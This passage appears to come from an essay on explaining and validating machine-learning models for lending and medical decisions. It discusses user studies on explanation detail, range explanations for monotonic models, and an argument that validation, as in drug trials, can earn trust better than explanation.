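A full additive model contains the missing information, but finding it takes work. In the FICO challenge model, a borrower whose external risk estimate is 60 can read from the table that an estimate of 64 would remove 0.782 points of risk. To learn whether that would change the decision, they would have to work through both layers of the model with all 23 features. Even with the apartment model's eight coefficients, people who saw all of them did worse than those who saw two or none.

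More detail may slow people down more than it reduces their accuracy. Slack and colleagues describe six studies by Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants in total, in which more complicated sets of rules made people slower but had no significant effect on their accuracy. The apartment and tree experiments found effects on accuracy as well. The tasks differed, and someone who takes an extra minute over a set of rules may still reach the right answer, while someone adding up eight products in their head probably won't.

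If a monotonic model's output increases with the account balance, the lender can replace the advice to save $14,000 with "$14,000 or more, if nothing else changes". This is hardly longer, and the monotonicity constraint ensures that it holds for every larger balance. The results of the user study mentioned earlier favoured ranges over single values, and Günther and colleagues cite an earlier study that also found regions easier to understand. Ranges are therefore a promising way to explain monotonic models.

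The order in which people see information may matter as much as the amount. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking decision makers for their own estimate first, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the model's internals until someone asks for them. They regard these as ideas to test, and their third and fourth experiments support only the first two. A lender could apply the third by giving applicants the range for their own case and offering the full curves on request.

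### Validation instead of explanation

Rozario and Čevora, who work for a consultancy, argue that explanations are the wrong way to earn trust. Patients take drugs they don't understand, including some that work in ways nobody can explain. They trust these drugs because researchers tested them in randomised trials and kept monitoring them afterwards. Rozario and Čevora argue that users of a model should likewise ask for rigorous validation and transparency, meaning access to the code and training data so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

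The apartment experiments give this view some support. Participants saw the model's record on ten practice apartments before making their own predictions. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to adopt the model's predictions unchanged, and seeing the coefficients didn't persuade them to. But the practice apartments were all ordinary, so a good record on them didn't show how the model would do on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

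The comparison with drugs also sets a higher standard than developers usually meet. In a trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, so they measure the effect of using it. Testing a model on past records measures only how well it predicts outcomes under the decisions people made at the time. The pneumonia model would have passed such a test despite its fault with asthma. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't. In the pneumonia project, researchers found the problem by looking at the learned rules, before any patients had to take the risk of such a trial.

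Validation also doesn't tell refused applicants what counted against them. It can, however, establish the direction of an input's effect, since a solver's proof of monotonicity validates one property of the model. Applicants can benefit from the proof without seeing the model, just as patients can benefit from a clinical trial without reading the report. Such a proof is also easier for outsiders to repeat than a test of accuracy, because an auditor needs only the model's formula and the stated domain, while testing accuracy requires customers' records, which a bank can't publish.
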